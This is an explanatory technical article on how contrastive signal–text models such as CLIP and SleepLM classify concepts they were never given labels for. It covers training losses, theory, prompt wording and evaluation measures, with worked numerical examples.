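# How models trained to match signals with text recognise concepts they were never given labels for, and where this fails

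## What the model learns from, and what "never labelled" can mean

A signal–text model is a machine-learning model trained on signals (recordings or images) paired with written descriptions. Training raises the matching score between a signal and its own description and lowers the score between that signal and other descriptions. The trained model can score any signal against any sentence, including one about a concept that had no labelled examples in training. These scores are often good enough to pick out the right signals, and the mistakes follow a pattern.

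*SleepLM* (Xu, Shuai and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on overnight sleep recordings cut into 30-second pieces, each with computer-generated captions. The captions name four kinds of event: central apnoea (a pause in breathing during which the chest and belly also stop moving), hypopnoea (a spell of shallow breathing), a fall in blood oxygen, and arousal (a brief shift towards waking). They never include the words "obstructive apnoea", which is a pause in breathing where the airway closes while the chest and belly keep straining for air. The model still picked out recordings of obstructive apnoea well above chance, from its written name alone.

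### Signals, embeddings and a shared space

The signal is the non-text input, which can be an image, a sound, or a recording of the heart, brain, breathing or movement. In the sleep study, it is a 30-second recording of brain waves, eye movements, breathing, heartbeat and muscle tone. An encoder is a neural network that turns an input into a vector, or list of numbers, called the input's embedding. A signal–text model has one encoder for signals and another for text. Both produce vectors of the same length, so a program can treat a recording and a sentence as points in the same space and measure how close they are.

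The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. For a signal embedding s and a text embedding t,

cos θ = (s · t) / (|s| |t|),

where s · t means multiplying the vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they stand at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Most models first scale every embedding to length one, which makes the bottom of the fraction 1.

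In a made-up space with two dimensions, a recording lies at (0.6, 0.8), the phrase "central apnoea" at (0.8, 0.6) and the phrase "deep sleep" at (1, 0). The recording scores 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96 against the first phrase and 0.6 against the second, so the model matches the recording to "central apnoea". Real shared spaces have hundreds of dimensions, but the scores are calculated the same way.

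An ordinary classifier's last layer has one output for each label on a fixed list, so it can only answer with a label from that list. Adding a label means collecting examples of it and training again. A signal–text model also has a text encoder, so the user can type in a new list of candidate names each time. The text encoder embeds the names, and the model picks the one whose embedding is most similar to the signal's. This is called zero-shot classification because it uses zero labelled examples of the classes. Like an ordinary classifier, the model picks the best-scoring name even if none of the names fits.

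### From lists of attributes to 400 million captions

The idea is much older than the large captioned datasets. Larochelle, Erhan and Bengio (2008), in *Zero-Data Learning of New Tasks*, proposed that a learner could start from a specification of a task instead of examples, and tested this on character recognition and on a ranking problem in drug discovery. Lampert, Nickisch and Harmeling (2009), in *Learning to detect unseen object classes by between-class attribute transfer*, studied the case where the training and test classes do not overlap. They described animals using an existing table of how strongly people associate 85 properties with each species. Their detector learned the properties from images of some animals, then used the table to recognise other animals without any training images of them.

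The term "zero-shot learning" comes from a brain-scan experiment published the same year. *Zero-Shot Learning with Semantic Output Codes*, by Palatucci, Pomerleau and colleagues, used scans of nine people who had each thought about the things named by 60 concrete words, including "bear", "truck" and "celery". Online workers answered 218 questions about each thing on a five-point scale (is it man-made? can you hold it?), so each word became a list of 218 numbers. A linear regression then learned to predict those numbers from a scan. Given a new scan, the program predicted the 218 answers and returned the word whose actual answers were closest to the prediction.

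To test this on words outside the training set, Palatucci and colleagues fitted the regression on 58 words and used it to tell the remaining two apart, for each of the 1,770 possible pairs. It was correct 80.9% of the time on average, ranging from 71.9% to 90.3% across participants, where guessing gives 50%. When they kept the same scans but replaced the workers' answers with counts of which words occur together in web text, the average dropped to 69.7%, so accuracy depended heavily on the quality of the descriptions.

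Choosing between two words is an easy test. When the program had to choose from 941 nouns, it ranked the right word first in 26 of 540 attempts, while chance would give fewer than one. Its wrong answers were often reasonable. For one participant's scan of "celery", it ranked beet, artichoke, grape and cabbage above the right answer. The program did worse when the choices were the left-out word and the 59 training words. It ranked the right word first only 12 times in 540, against nine expected by chance, because its predictions were biased towards the words used to train the regression.

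Palatucci and colleagues also worked out when such a scheme should succeed. The last step returns the right word if the predicted answers are closer to that word than to any other, so it can tolerate more wrong answers when the word has no near neighbours. For a simplified version with p yes/no features and room for τ mistakes, they allow each feature an error rate of τ/p. With 218 features, that is about 9% per feature if there is room for 20 mistakes, and about 2% if there is room for five. The guarantee requires more training data as τ shrinks.

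Answering 218 questions about each of twenty thousand objects would take a lot of work. In 2013 Frome, Corrado and colleagues, in *DeViSE*, replaced the questions with word vectors, which a language model had learned from 5.4 billion words of Wikipedia by predicting nearby words. Words that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors, so the terms closest to "tiger shark" were nearly all names of other sharks. Frome and colleagues then took an image network that could sort photographs into 1,000 classes from ImageNet, a large labelled photograph collection, removed its final layer, and retrained the network to output the word vector of the correct label.

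The network could now name things it had no pictures of. Frome and colleagues tested it on 1,589 new classes close to the training classes in ImageNet's tree of categories. Its first guess was right 6.0% of the time, roughly a hundred times the rate of blind guessing, and the right label was among its first 20 guesses 36.4% of the time. With all 20,841 new labels as candidates, the first guess was right 0.8% of the time. A fixed-list classifier would score zero on this test because none of the right answers is on its list. But the pull towards training classes seen in the brain scans appeared here too. Adding the 1,000 old labels to the 1,589 new ones as possible answers reduced first-guess accuracy from 6.0% to 0.8%.

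In *Predicting Deep Zero-Shot Convolutional Neural Networks using Textual Descriptions*, Ba, Swersky and colleagues (2015) used whole passages, such as Wikipedia articles, instead of single words, and generated the image classifier's weights from the text.

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained an image encoder and a text encoder together, from scratch, on 400 million image–text pairs from the internet, and called the result CLIP. Its method, contrastive training on true and mismatched pairs, simplifies that of ConVIRT, an earlier system for medical images that had learned from a few hundred thousand images at most. Given only the class names, CLIP identified 76.2% of ImageNet photographs correctly. The previous system to attempt this got 11.5%. CLIP's accuracy matched that of a standard network trained on 1.28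 million labelled ImageNet images. Radford and colleagues caution that the improvement over the older system is not a fair comparison of the methods, because CLIP had ten times the data and probably over a thousand times the training computation.

### Three grades of "unseen"

Radford and colleagues say openly that they use "zero-shot" more loosely than was customary in computer vision. They apply it to datasets the model has not trained on, whereas earlier work mostly applied it to classes the model had not seen. The difference is large because CLIP's training captions very probably contained many of ImageNet's class names, even though CLIP never had ImageNet's labels. To gather image-text pairs, they searched for texts containing any of 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 pairs per query. The queries included every entry in WordNet, a database that groups English synonyms, and ImageNet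 takes its class names from WordNet. A model can learn much the same thing from a photograph captioned "toucan on a branch" as from one labelled "toucan". OpenAI has kept the pairs private, so outsiders cannot count how many captions contain ImageNet's class names.

It helps to separate three situations that the one term covers.

| Grade | Name in training texts? | Signals in training data? | Example |
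|---|---|---|---|
| Unlabelled: never a class label | Possibly | Possibly | ImageNet classes, for CLIP |
| Unnamed: name missing from the texts | No | Possibly | Obstructive apnoea, for SleepLM |
| Absent: name and signals both kept out | No | No | The two left-out words in the brain scans of Palatucci and colleagues |

A model may score well on a concept it was never given labels for because its training captions paired the concept's name with the right kind of signal, perhaps thousands of times. It would then have learned the pairing in the ordinary way. We therefore can't use such a score to predict how well the model would recognise a concept whose name never appeared in the captions.

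When the captions never name a concept, the text encoder has to place an unfamiliar phrase using the words and phrases it knows. The signal encoder's task may be easier. Xu and colleagues kept the names of certain breathing pauses out of the captions, but they do not describe removing the recordings of those pauses. The signal encoder could therefore have learned from recordings of obstructive apnoeas during training, paired with captions about airflow and oxygen. Success under those conditions does not show whether the model could handle a kind of signal it had never processed.

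With an absent concept, neither side has that help. Among the early studies, the brain-scan experiment comes closest to this case. Its regression used neither the scans of the two left-out words nor the workers' answers about them, and the program used those answers only when it had to choose. An absent concept can still be similar to concepts in the training set. The 60 words fell into 12 categories of five, so leaving out "bear" and "dog" still left "cat", "cow" and "horse" for training. The grade describes what the experimenters withheld, but difficulty also depends on how far the concept is from everything they kept, so an absent concept can be easy to recognise and an unlabelled one hard.

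DeViSE does not fit the scheme neatly. Its new classes had no training images, but Wikipedia text supplied their names and a good indication of what they resembled. They count as unlabelled in the table because their names were in the training text, but recognising them was a much harder task for the image network than ImageNet was for CLIP.

### Four ways of keeping score

Studies in this area report their results in different measures, and the same model can look strong in one and weak in another.

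AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing gives 0.5. With cases ranked from highest score to lowest, average precision is the share of cases so far that are positive, measured at each positive case and then averaged. Mean average precision (mAP) is its mean over all classes. Balanced accuracy and F1 both need a cut-off score for answering "yes". Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positives found and the share of negatives correctly rejected. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of "yes" answers that are right) and recall (the share of positives found).

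Suppose a model ranks ten recordings, two of which contain a breathing pause. Those two rank first and third, and the cut-off falls after the fourth recording. Now suppose we make negatives (recordings without a pause) ten times as common by replacing each one with ten that get the same score.

| Measure | 2 pauses in 10 recordings | 2 pauses in 82 recordings |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.94 | 0.94 |
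| Average precision | 0.83 | 0.58 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| F1 | 0.67 | 0.17 |

The model has not changed. AUROC and balanced accuracy stay the same because they treat positives and negatives separately, while average precision and F1 fall because there are more false alarms. For a rare condition, average precision and F1 are closer to what a clinician would notice, which is how many of the alerts are real.

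In a test where half the cases are positive, an F1 of 0.8 is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that says "yes" to everything earns 0.67. Its balanced accuracy is only 0.5. The two measures can also give different rankings of the same tasks. In SleepLM, whose captions named neither obstructive nor mixed apnoea, obstructive apnoea has the slightly higher F1 but the lower balanced accuracy.

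## How contrastive training aligns signals with text

All of these scores depend on where the two encoders place a recording and a phrase in the shared space. If both encoders start from random weights, a recording of deep sleep is initially no closer to the phrase "deep sleep" than to any other phrase. Contrastive training changes this by repeatedly training the model to match each signal in a batch with its caption.

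### One training step

The training program draws N signal–text pairs at random. The encoders produce signal embeddings s₁ to s_N and text embeddings t₁ to t_N, all scaled to length one. The program then computes an N × N table of cosine similarities, where c_ij = s_i · t_j compares signal i with text j. The true pairs lie on the diagonal, and every other entry counts as a mismatch. Xu and colleagues trained SleepLM with batches of 384 pairs, so each batch has 147,072 mismatches. CLIP's batches of 32,768 pairs each have more than a billion.

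The loss is a number that training tries to make small. The usual one is InfoNCE. For signal i it is

loss(signal i) = −log [ exp(c_ii / T) / Σ_j exp(c_ij / T) ],

where the sum runs over all N captions in the batch. The fraction is the share of probability that the model gives to the right caption. The same calculation down each column, with the caption fixed and the signals competing, gives loss(text i). The full loss is symmetric and averages the two:

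L = (1/2N) Σ_i [ loss(signal i) + loss(text i) ].

T is the temperature. Dividing by a small T magnifies the differences between similarities before the exponential turns them into shares.

For example, a recording of central apnoea might appear in either of two batches of three, both with T = 0.1. In the first batch, the other two captions are unrelated to the recording. In the second, one of the other captions describes a sibling, meaning another concept in the same broader category.

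| Batch | Caption | Similarity | exp(similarity / 0.1) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated rivals | Central apnoea (its own) | 0.80 | 2,981 | 99.2% |
| | Deep sleep | 0.30 | 20 | 0.7% |
| | Arousal | 0.10 | 3 | 0.1% |
| One sibling | Central apnoea (its own) | 0.80 | 2,981 | 62.0% |
| | Hypopnoea (sibling) | 0.75 | 1,808 | 37.6% |
| | Deep sleep | 0.30 | 20 | 0.4% |

The loss for this recording is −log 0.992, or about 0.01, in the first batch and −log 0.620, or about 0.48, in the second.

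The shares also determine how the embedding moves. Writing p_ij for the share that signal i gives to caption j, the loss falls fastest when s_i moves in the direction

t_i − Σ_j p_ij t_j,

which is towards its own caption and away from the weighted average of all the captions in the batch. In the first batch this amounts to a pull of 0.008 towards "central apnoea", so almost nothing happens. In the second the pull is 0.38, fifty times stronger, and 99% of the push is away from "hypopnoea". Whatever the two sibling captions have in common cancels out of the difference, so the recording moves along the features that tell them apart. Captions move by the same rule, towards their own signals and away from the others.

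However, the optimiser can move an embedding only by adjusting the encoders' weights, and every other input passes through the same weights. A step that improves the match for one recording therefore also moves the embeddings of similar recordings, including recordings of things that no caption names.

The temperature determines how large a lead is enough to make the loss small. Radford and colleagues had CLIP learn its temperature during training, starting at 0.07 and with a minimum of 0.01. At 0.01, the sibling in the example would add only 0.007 to the loss, because a lead of 0.05 is five times the temperature. Training would then do little to separate the two further.

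Xu and colleagues' printed formula for SleepLM leaves the true pair out of the denominator. The rivals' shares then always add up to one, so the pull has full strength even in an easy batch, and training no longer concentrates on batches that contain a sibling. Li, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Consistency and Generalization of Contrastive Representation Learning*, favour this omission, citing earlier experiments in which it worked better, but add that the difference may be negligible with very many rivals.

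### Siblings have to meet in a batch

The strong push in the example happened only because a hypopnoea caption was in the same batch. With random batches, the chance that a caption type with frequency f appears among the other N − 1 captions is 1 − (1 − f)^(N−1).

| Frequency of the caption type | Batch of 384 | Batch of 32,768 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 98% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 32% | Almost 100% |
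| 0.01% | 4% | 96% |
| 0.001% | 0.4% | 28% |

SleepLM's training goes through the data 15 times, so each recording appears in 15 batches. A caption type with a frequency of 0.1% would appear in about five of them. If two siblings are both that rare, only about one batch in ten contains both. A name that never occurs in the captions is never in a batch with its siblings, so this loss never directly pushes it away from them.

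Common captions cause the opposite problem. If a type of caption makes up 10% of the data, about 38 of the other 383 captions in the batch will be of that type, and the loss treats them all as wrong. Captions that are identical word for word do little harm, because the pull and the push on the signal cancel. But when captions say the same thing in different words, training pulls the signal toward the wording of its own caption and away from the other wordings. *Understanding Transferable Representation Learning and Zero-Shot Transfer in CLIP* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of two photographs in one batch that both show a stop sign. Each photograph's caption also fits the other photograph, but the loss treats both of these pairings as mismatches.

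### Scoring each pair separately

Zhai, Mustafa and colleagues (2023), in *Sigmoid Loss for Language Image Pre-Training*, replaced the competition between captions with a yes-or-no question about each pair. Their method, SigLIP, uses the loss

L = (1/N) Σ_i Σ_j log [ 1 + exp( −z_ij (c_ij / T + b) ) ],

where z_ij is +1 for a true pair and −1 for a mismatch. The number b is a learned bias that starts at −10, with T starting at 0.1. Mismatches vastly outnumber true pairs, which is why the bias is there. Suppose every similarity is near zero at the start and the batch holds 16,384 pairs. Without b, the mismatches for one signal would add over 11,000 to the loss, against 0.7 for its true pair, and the first steps would do little except push everything apart. With b = −10 the mismatches add 0.7 and the true pair 10, so training starts by pulling true pairs together. In a test on ImageNet, this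 bias raised zero-shot accuracy from 62.0% to 63.0%.

How strongly InfoNCE pushes down a sibling's score depends on how that score compares with the others in the batch. The sigmoid loss uses only the sibling's own score, so it keeps pushing until that score is low, even if the true caption already scores highest. Both losses apply this push only to siblings that are in the batch.

Zhai and colleagues found that the sigmoid loss clearly outperformed the softmax loss (InfoNCE) in batches below about 16,000 and roughly matched it above that. When both encoders were trained, SigLIP did best at a batch size of about 32,000 and the softmax loss at about 98,000, and both did worse at 307,000. For training texts in over 100 languages, they had expected larger batches to help by supplying more rivals in the same language, but they saw no clear improvement beyond 32,000. Larger batches bring siblings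 together more often, as the table shows, but accuracy stops rising well before batches are large enough to include every rare sibling.

Most of what a model learns from mismatches comes from a few of them. Zhai and colleagues took batches of about 16,000 pairs and discarded mismatches until 1.6 remained per true pair. Keeping the hardest mismatches almost preserved accuracy, discarding at random lowered it, and keeping the easiest did not work at all. This fits the example above, where the unrelated captions hardly moved the recording. It is also why some researchers deliberately choose hard mismatches, a method covered later with other ways of separating siblings.

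### Captioning and reconstruction losses

A contrastive loss rewards the signal encoder only for features that help pick the right caption out of the batch. If the batch contains no other breathing event, detecting that something is wrong with the breathing may be enough. Two common additions require the encoder to capture more detail.

A captioning loss trains a text decoder to write the caption word by word from the signal's embeddings. The loss is −Σ log P(word | earlier words, signal), summed over the words of the caption. Where the caption contains "central", the decoder is trained to give that word a higher probability than any other word in its vocabulary, whatever else is in the batch. A captioning loss can therefore teach the difference between two sibling concepts that are named in captions but never appear in the same batch.

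A reconstruction loss uses no text. It trains another decoder to recreate the original signal, usually by minimising the squared error. Its purpose is to stop the signal encoder from discarding details that the captions don't mention, since those details could be what distinguishes an unnamed concept.

SleepLM uses all three, with weights of 1.0 for the contrastive loss, 2.0 for captioning and 0.1 for reconstruction. Xu and colleagues compared versions of the model on classifying sleep stages and on finding which of 2,000 recordings matches a caption.

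| Version | Sleep-stage accuracy | Right recording ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| Captioning only | 72.0% | Not applicable |
| Contrastive only | 74.6% | 74.3% |
| Contrastive and captioning | 76.0% | 77.5% |
| All three losses | 76.9% | 82.5% |

Xu and colleagues also tried a different signal encoder in this comparison, so the losses may not explain all of the differences. In a cleaner test, they removed only the reconstruction loss from the full model. Sleep-stage accuracy fell from 76.9% to 74.1%, and accuracy on breathing and other events fell less, from 74.3% to 73.2%. These tests covered sleep stages and the events that the captions name. The researchers do not report the same comparison for obstructive apnoea, so the benefit for unnamed concepts is still a reasonable guess.

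Training a model only to caption images is a slow way to teach it zero-shot classification. Radford and colleagues first trained a model to predict the exact words of each caption. It learned to recognise ImageNet classes a third as fast as a simpler model that predicted which words occurred, in any order. Switching the simpler model to a contrastive loss made it learn four times faster.

### Starting from a pretrained text encoder

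CLIP's text encoder started from random weights and learned language only from the training captions. Many medical and sensor datasets have far fewer captions, and those captions are much less varied. A model can instead start with a text encoder that has already learned from a large body of ordinary text, typically by predicting missing words. Chen and colleagues did this with DistilBERT, a compact language model, to speed up training.

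Like the word vectors in DeViSE, such an encoder already places related terms close together, but it has no link to signals. "Obstructive apnoea" would start out near "central apnoea" even if the captions contained only the second. When contrastive training moves "central apnoea" towards its signals, the shared weights tend to move the related phrase too. Two terms can appear in the same textbooks and sentences while their recordings differ in ways that matter clinically, so this initial closeness helps the model find the right group of related concepts but may make it harder to distinguish between them.

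Contrastive training can also overwrite what the encoder learned from text. *Bigger Text Encoders Can Hurt CLIP Zero-Shot Performance* (Char, Domingo-Enrich and Balestriero, 2026) notes that researchers usually protect a pretrained encoder by freezing its weights or by reducing weight decay, which steadily shrinks weights during training.

A larger text encoder does not make up for limited text. Char and colleagues trained 30 combinations of five image encoders and six text encoders from scratch, on sets of about 3 million and 12 million image–text pairs, and tested each on 30 zero-shot tasks. For most image encoders, accuracy rose with the size of the text encoder, peaked, and then fell, most of all on tasks with fine-grained classes. On the larger dataset, a standard pair of encoders averaged 37.7%, and replacing its 63-million-parameter text encoder with one of 18 million raised the average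 to 38.1%.

The oversized text encoders were overfitting, matching the training pairs better but performing worse on new tasks. Ordinary classifiers trained on the image embeddings never lost accuracy as the text encoder grew, so the image embeddings themselves were fine. In the shared space, Char and colleagues measured how evenly the embeddings spread over the sphere of length-one vectors (uniformity) and how close true pairs lie (alignment). Larger text encoders improved uniformity but worsened alignment. Applying stronger weight decay only to the text encoder restored the lost accuracy and often raised it further. Char and colleagues did not test text encoders pretrained on language, which may behave differently.

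### What theory proves about zero-shot transfer

Chen and colleagues proved that a model with a low enough contrastive loss will also classify well from written names. Their proof makes three main assumptions:

- Each signal and its caption share one feature out of a finite list, such as "stop sign". Once you know that feature, the rest of the signal tells you nothing about the rest of the caption.
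- Some scoring function exists that gives matching pairs a higher score than mismatched ones by at least a margin γ, with rare exceptions, and gives similar scores to all pairs that share a feature.
- Training gets within ε of the loss of that scoring function.

In the simplest case, where there are no exceptions and no variation in scores, the chance that the right name is missing from the model's top r guesses is at most ε′ / log(1 + r), with

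ε′ = (C + 2) (ε + 2N exp(−γ / T)).

C grows in proportion to 1/(pN), ignoring logarithmic factors, where p is the frequency of the rarest feature in the training data.

With perfect training (ε = 0), a batch of 384, a temperature of 0.01 and a margin of 0.1, the second bracket is 0.035, and the guaranteed limit on first-guess error is at best about 10%. If the closest two concepts are only 0.05 apart, the bracket rises to 5.2 and the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees nothing. One pair this close is enough, because γ must hold for every pair of concepts. The factor C also weakens the guarantee for rare concepts, and at p = 0 there is no guarantee. The guarantee therefore covers unlabelled concepts whose signals and descriptions occurred together in training, but not concepts that were unnamed or absent.

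In the same work, Chen and colleagues explain why training must also push mismatched pairs apart. They constructed a case in which a model trained only to bring its output close to the matching text, by squared error, keeps making zero-shot mistakes however much data it has. When they trained real encoders only to pull true pairs together, accuracy on ten classes of small photographs was 10.0%, the level of guessing, against 63.9% with the contrastive loss. They also proved that contrastive training may leave the true pair ahead by a margin only about as large as the temperature, even where a larger margin is possible, because the push fades once the lead reaches a few times the temperature. Adding a term to the usual loss that pulls true pairs together raised accuracy on five of six datasets, and by an average of 2.1 percentage points across all six.

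Later work has loosened some of these limits. Mehta and Harchaoui (2025), in *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction*, object that Chen and colleagues' bound gets worse as batches grow, may stay above zero even after perfect training, and doesn't account for how the user words the class names. They treat zero-shot classification as two steps, from signal to caption and then from caption to class, and split its error into three parts. Residual dependence is the information about the class that is in the signal but missing from the caption. Prompt bias is the mismatch between the user's wording and the captions that actually go with the class. Estimation error comes from limited data.

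Residual dependence is the part most relevant to unnamed concepts. If the captions recorded only that airflow had stopped, they would not distinguish obstructive from central apnoea, even though the chest movements in the recording would. More training on such captions would not fix this. In simulations, CLIP-style models came close to the best possible classifier as Mehta and Harchaoui reduced the residual dependence towards zero. Their theory assumes that signals come with the same kinds of caption at test time as in training, and they derived the estimation error for statistical methods simpler than neural networks.

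Earlier bounds worsened as the number of mismatches grew, although practitioners find that more mismatches help. Li and colleagues proved a bound that shrinks as 1/√m + 1/√n for m mismatched texts and n true pairs, so extra mismatches help until the number of true pairs becomes the limit. They also proved that as the contrastive loss approaches its minimum, the chance that a matching text outranks a randomly chosen mismatched one approaches the best achievable value. This measure works like AUROC and is barely affected by rare siblings. If a sibling makes up 0.1% of the texts, a model that always ranks it above the right caption loses only 0.001 on this measure.

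None of this covers a class that was missing from training. *Provable Cross-Modal Transfer of Hierarchical Concept Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2026) gives conditions under which a simplified contrastive loss transfers a hierarchy of concepts from images to text, which is relevant to where the embeddings of new class names fall. *CAST* (Heyden, Ullah and colleagues, 2026) addresses new classes directly. It combines an ordinary image classifier with CLIP's text encoder, and uses the known classes to fit a linear map from each class name's embedding to the classifier's weights for that class. Applying the map to a new name's embedding produces weights for that class without any pictures of it.

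Their error bound has three terms: one for how far the classifier departs from an ideal geometry, one for how far CLIP is from perfect training, and one proportional to ρ, the length of the part of the new name's embedding that no combination of the known names' embeddings can produce. If the known names span only the first two dimensions of a three-dimensional space, a new name at (0.60, 0.64, 0.48) has ρ = 0.48, and the fitted map ignores its third coordinate. Heyden and colleagues assumed in the proof that the map extends to new names, then checked that assumption by experiment.

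On photographs of animals, accuracy on new classes was mostly 60–80%, and on bird species 22–36%. Across four datasets, accuracy fell as the average ρ rose. Part of that fall may be due to the number of new classes to choose from, which is 10 in the standard animal test and 50 in the bird test. Within the animal dataset, where this number is fixed, classes with ρ near zero, such as dolphin and giraffe, received nearly the same weights that training on their pictures would have given them, while blue whale had the highest ρ and the largest error. The measure stops being useful once the known names span the whole space, because ρ is then zero for every new name. A ρ of zero also does not show whether the new name lies a safe distance from its siblings.

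## How a written name becomes a classifier

After training, the encoders stay fixed. Zero-shot classification then takes five steps:

1. Put each class name into one or more phrases, such as "a photo of a heron".
2. Embed the phrases with the text encoder and scale each embedding to length one.
3. Average the embeddings that belong to the same class and rescale the result to length one. This vector is the class's text anchor.
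4. Embed the signal and compute its cosine similarity with every anchor.
5. Choose the class with the highest score or, for a yes-or-no question, compare an anchor for "yes" with an anchor for "no".

The first three steps do not involve the signal, so a program can do them once and reuse the anchors for every recording.

### Writing the names and averaging the wordings

A class name alone is often a poor input. Radford and colleagues found that CLIP's training captions were mostly sentences and rarely single words. Single words can also be ambiguous. ImageNet has separate classes for construction cranes and the birds, and "boxer" in a dataset of pets means a breed of dog, not an athlete. Using the phrase "A photo of a {label}." instead of the label alone raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points. Adding "a type of pet" helped with pets.

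Averaging the embeddings from 80 templates, including "a photo of a big {label}" and "a photo of a small {label}", raised accuracy by another 3.5 points. The average keeps what the embeddings have in common, while the effects of words like "big" and "small" partly cancel.

Some researchers average the scores instead of the embeddings. *Temporal Inversion for Learning Interval Change in Chest X-Rays* (2026) uses 12 to 17 phrases for each answer to a question such as whether a collapsed lung is improving, and averages their similarities. The two methods can pick different classes. Suppose a recording lies at (0.6, 0.8) and the two phrases for class A lie at (1, 0) and (0, 1). The phrases score 0.6 and 0.8, which average 0.70. Both phrases for class B have the same embedding, which scores 0.80, so B wins. But the average of A's two embeddings is (0.5, 0.5), which becomes (0.71, 0.71) after rescaling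 and scores 0.99, so A wins if the embeddings are averaged. Rescaling favours classes whose phrases have widely spread embeddings, because their average is shorter and grows more when stretched back to length one.

The choice of words can greatly affect results. Chowers, Barzelay and colleagues (2026), in *Is the Modality Gap a Bug or a Feature?*, report that changing the template can reduce a model's accuracy by more than 6%. Even near-synonyms give different results in *Investigating Zero-Shot Diagnostic Pathology in Vision-Language Models with Efficient Prompt Design* (2025), which compares three medical terms for the same abnormal tissue. "Dysplasia" worked best for one model (AUROC 0.711), "atypia" for a second (0.794) and "precancerous" for a third (0.904). A user with no labelled examples cannot tell which term suits the model.

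### The anchors are a linear classifier's weights

For a signal embedding s and a class anchor t_c, the model's score is

score_c = (t_c / T) · s,

where T is the temperature. This is a linear classifier whose weights for class c are t_c / T. In an ordinary classifier, training on labelled examples sets those weights. Here the text encoder produces them from a phrase, as in the earlier work of Ba and colleagues. Radford and colleagues describe each CLIP training step as practice for this: each batch is a classification problem with one example per class and captions for class names.

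A trained linear classifier usually also has a bias for each class, a number added to the class's score regardless of the signal. Training can adjust this number if the classifier predicts a class too often or too rarely. The zero-shot classifier has no biases.

The weights from text are useful but not the best available. On most of the datasets that Radford and colleagues tried, a linear classifier trained with full labels on the same image embeddings beat the zero-shot classifier by 10 to 25%. On average, the zero-shot classifier did about as well as a linear classifier trained on four labelled examples per class. The image embeddings therefore contained information that the zero-shot classifier did not use.

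### Choosing one name from several

When exactly one name applies, the model picks the highest score. To express the scores as percentages, a program divides them by the temperature and applies softmax, the same calculation as in the contrastive loss. A made-up recording from a movement sensor might give these results:

| Anchor | Similarity | Share at T = 0.01 | Share at T = 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
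| Running | 0.31 | 88.1% | 49.3% |
| Descending stairs | 0.29 | 11.9% | 37.1% |
| Vacuum cleaning | 0.22 | 0.01% | 13.6% |

"Running" gets the largest share at either temperature, 88% at the lower and 49% at the higher. The shares also depend on which names are on the list. If the user leaves out "running", "descending stairs" gets 99.9% at the lower temperature, although the recording is no more similar to it than before.

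The softmax can also give a high share to a wrong name. *ViLU* (Lafon, Karmim and colleagues, 2025) shows a photograph of an American Eskimo dog that a model labels "Siberian husky" with high confidence. The softmax only compares the names with each other, and "Siberian husky" scored well above the rest.

### Answering yes or no

A chest X-ray can show several conditions at once, so it makes no sense to let their names compete for shares that add up to 100%. The usual solution is to ask about each condition separately, with a positive anchor t₊ such as "atelectasis" (a partly collapsed lung) and a negative anchor t₋ such as "no atelectasis". *Non-Contrastive Vision-Language Learning with Predictive Embedding Alignment* (2026) does this for five conditions. A softmax over two anchors simplifies to

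P(yes) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s · (t₊ − t₋) / T)).

Basaran, Ceylan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Words Matter?* that only the difference between the anchors matters. Anything the two phrases share cancels, including whatever marks them both as descriptions of a chest X-ray. The length of the difference is √(2 − 2ρ), where ρ is the cosine similarity of the two anchors. If ρ = 0.95, the length is 0.32, so no signal can score more than 0.32 higher on one anchor than on the other.

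The negative anchor partly defines the question. Suppose an X-ray shows atelectasis but no pneumonia, and the temperature is 0.05:

| Phrase | Similarity to the X-ray |
|---|---|
| "Pneumonia" | 0.30 |
| "No pneumonia" | 0.32 |
| "Lungs are clear" | 0.22 |

Against "no pneumonia", the difference is −0.02 and P(yes) is 40%, so the answer is no. Against "lungs are clear", the difference is +0.08 and P(yes) is 83%, so the answer is yes. The second comparison tests whether the image looks more like pneumonia than like healthy lungs, so images of many other lung diseases could also produce a yes. *ELIXR* (2023) uses both kinds of negative phrase. It pairs pneumonia with "lungs are clear" and "no acute cardiopulmonary process", but pairs pneumothorax, air trapped outside the lung, with "no pneumothorax".

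Small changes to the negative phrase can have large effects on performance. In *Making the Most of Text Semantics to Improve Biomedical Vision–Language Processing* (2022), a baseline model detected pneumonia with an AUROC of 0.731 when the negative phrase was "There is no evidence of acute pneumonia". Shortening it to "No evidence of pneumonia" raised the AUROC to 0.815. For a model with a text encoder built for radiology reports, the same edit changed the AUROC by only 0.009.

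*Xplainer* (2023) compares a positive phrase with a negated one because a cut-off on the positive score alone separates presence from absence poorly. The pair also supplies a natural cut-off, P(yes) = 50%. But adding the negated phrase can make the ranking of images worse. *Bi-MCQ* (Kim and Lee, 2026) tested three chest X-ray models with "There is [disease]", first alone and then combined with "There is no [disease]". On one large dataset, adding the negated phrase lowered every model's average AUROC, from 0.811 to 0.773, from 0.788 to 0.602 and from 0.687 to 0.562. These models handle the word "no" poorly, so the negated phrase often scored highest on the wrong images.

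All this applies when both encoders stay fixed. Basaran and colleagues studied detectors in which a small network on the image side learns from examples to fit a given pair of anchors. Across seven medical datasets, pairs of random vectors worked almost as well as the correct medical phrases if the vectors were as far apart as the phrases' anchors. The average AUROC gaps were at most 0.0026. The network could rotate the image embeddings to suit any such pair. A zero-shot classifier has no such training, so it can't compensate for a badly placed anchor.

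### Why a true match can score only 0.3

A similarity as low as 0.3 can be typical of a correct match. In ImageBind, a model that puts images, text, sound and other signals in one space, images and their own captions have an average similarity of 0.311, according to *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval* (2024).

Scores are this low largely because of the modality gap: signal and text embeddings tend to occupy separate regions of the shared space, even though training pulls true pairs together. Sharma and Saxena (2026), in *One Geometry, Different Outcomes*, found that a single direction accounts for 94.4 to 99.9% of the squared distance between the average image and the average text in CLIP and SigLIP models. Position along that direction alone separated images from texts perfectly.

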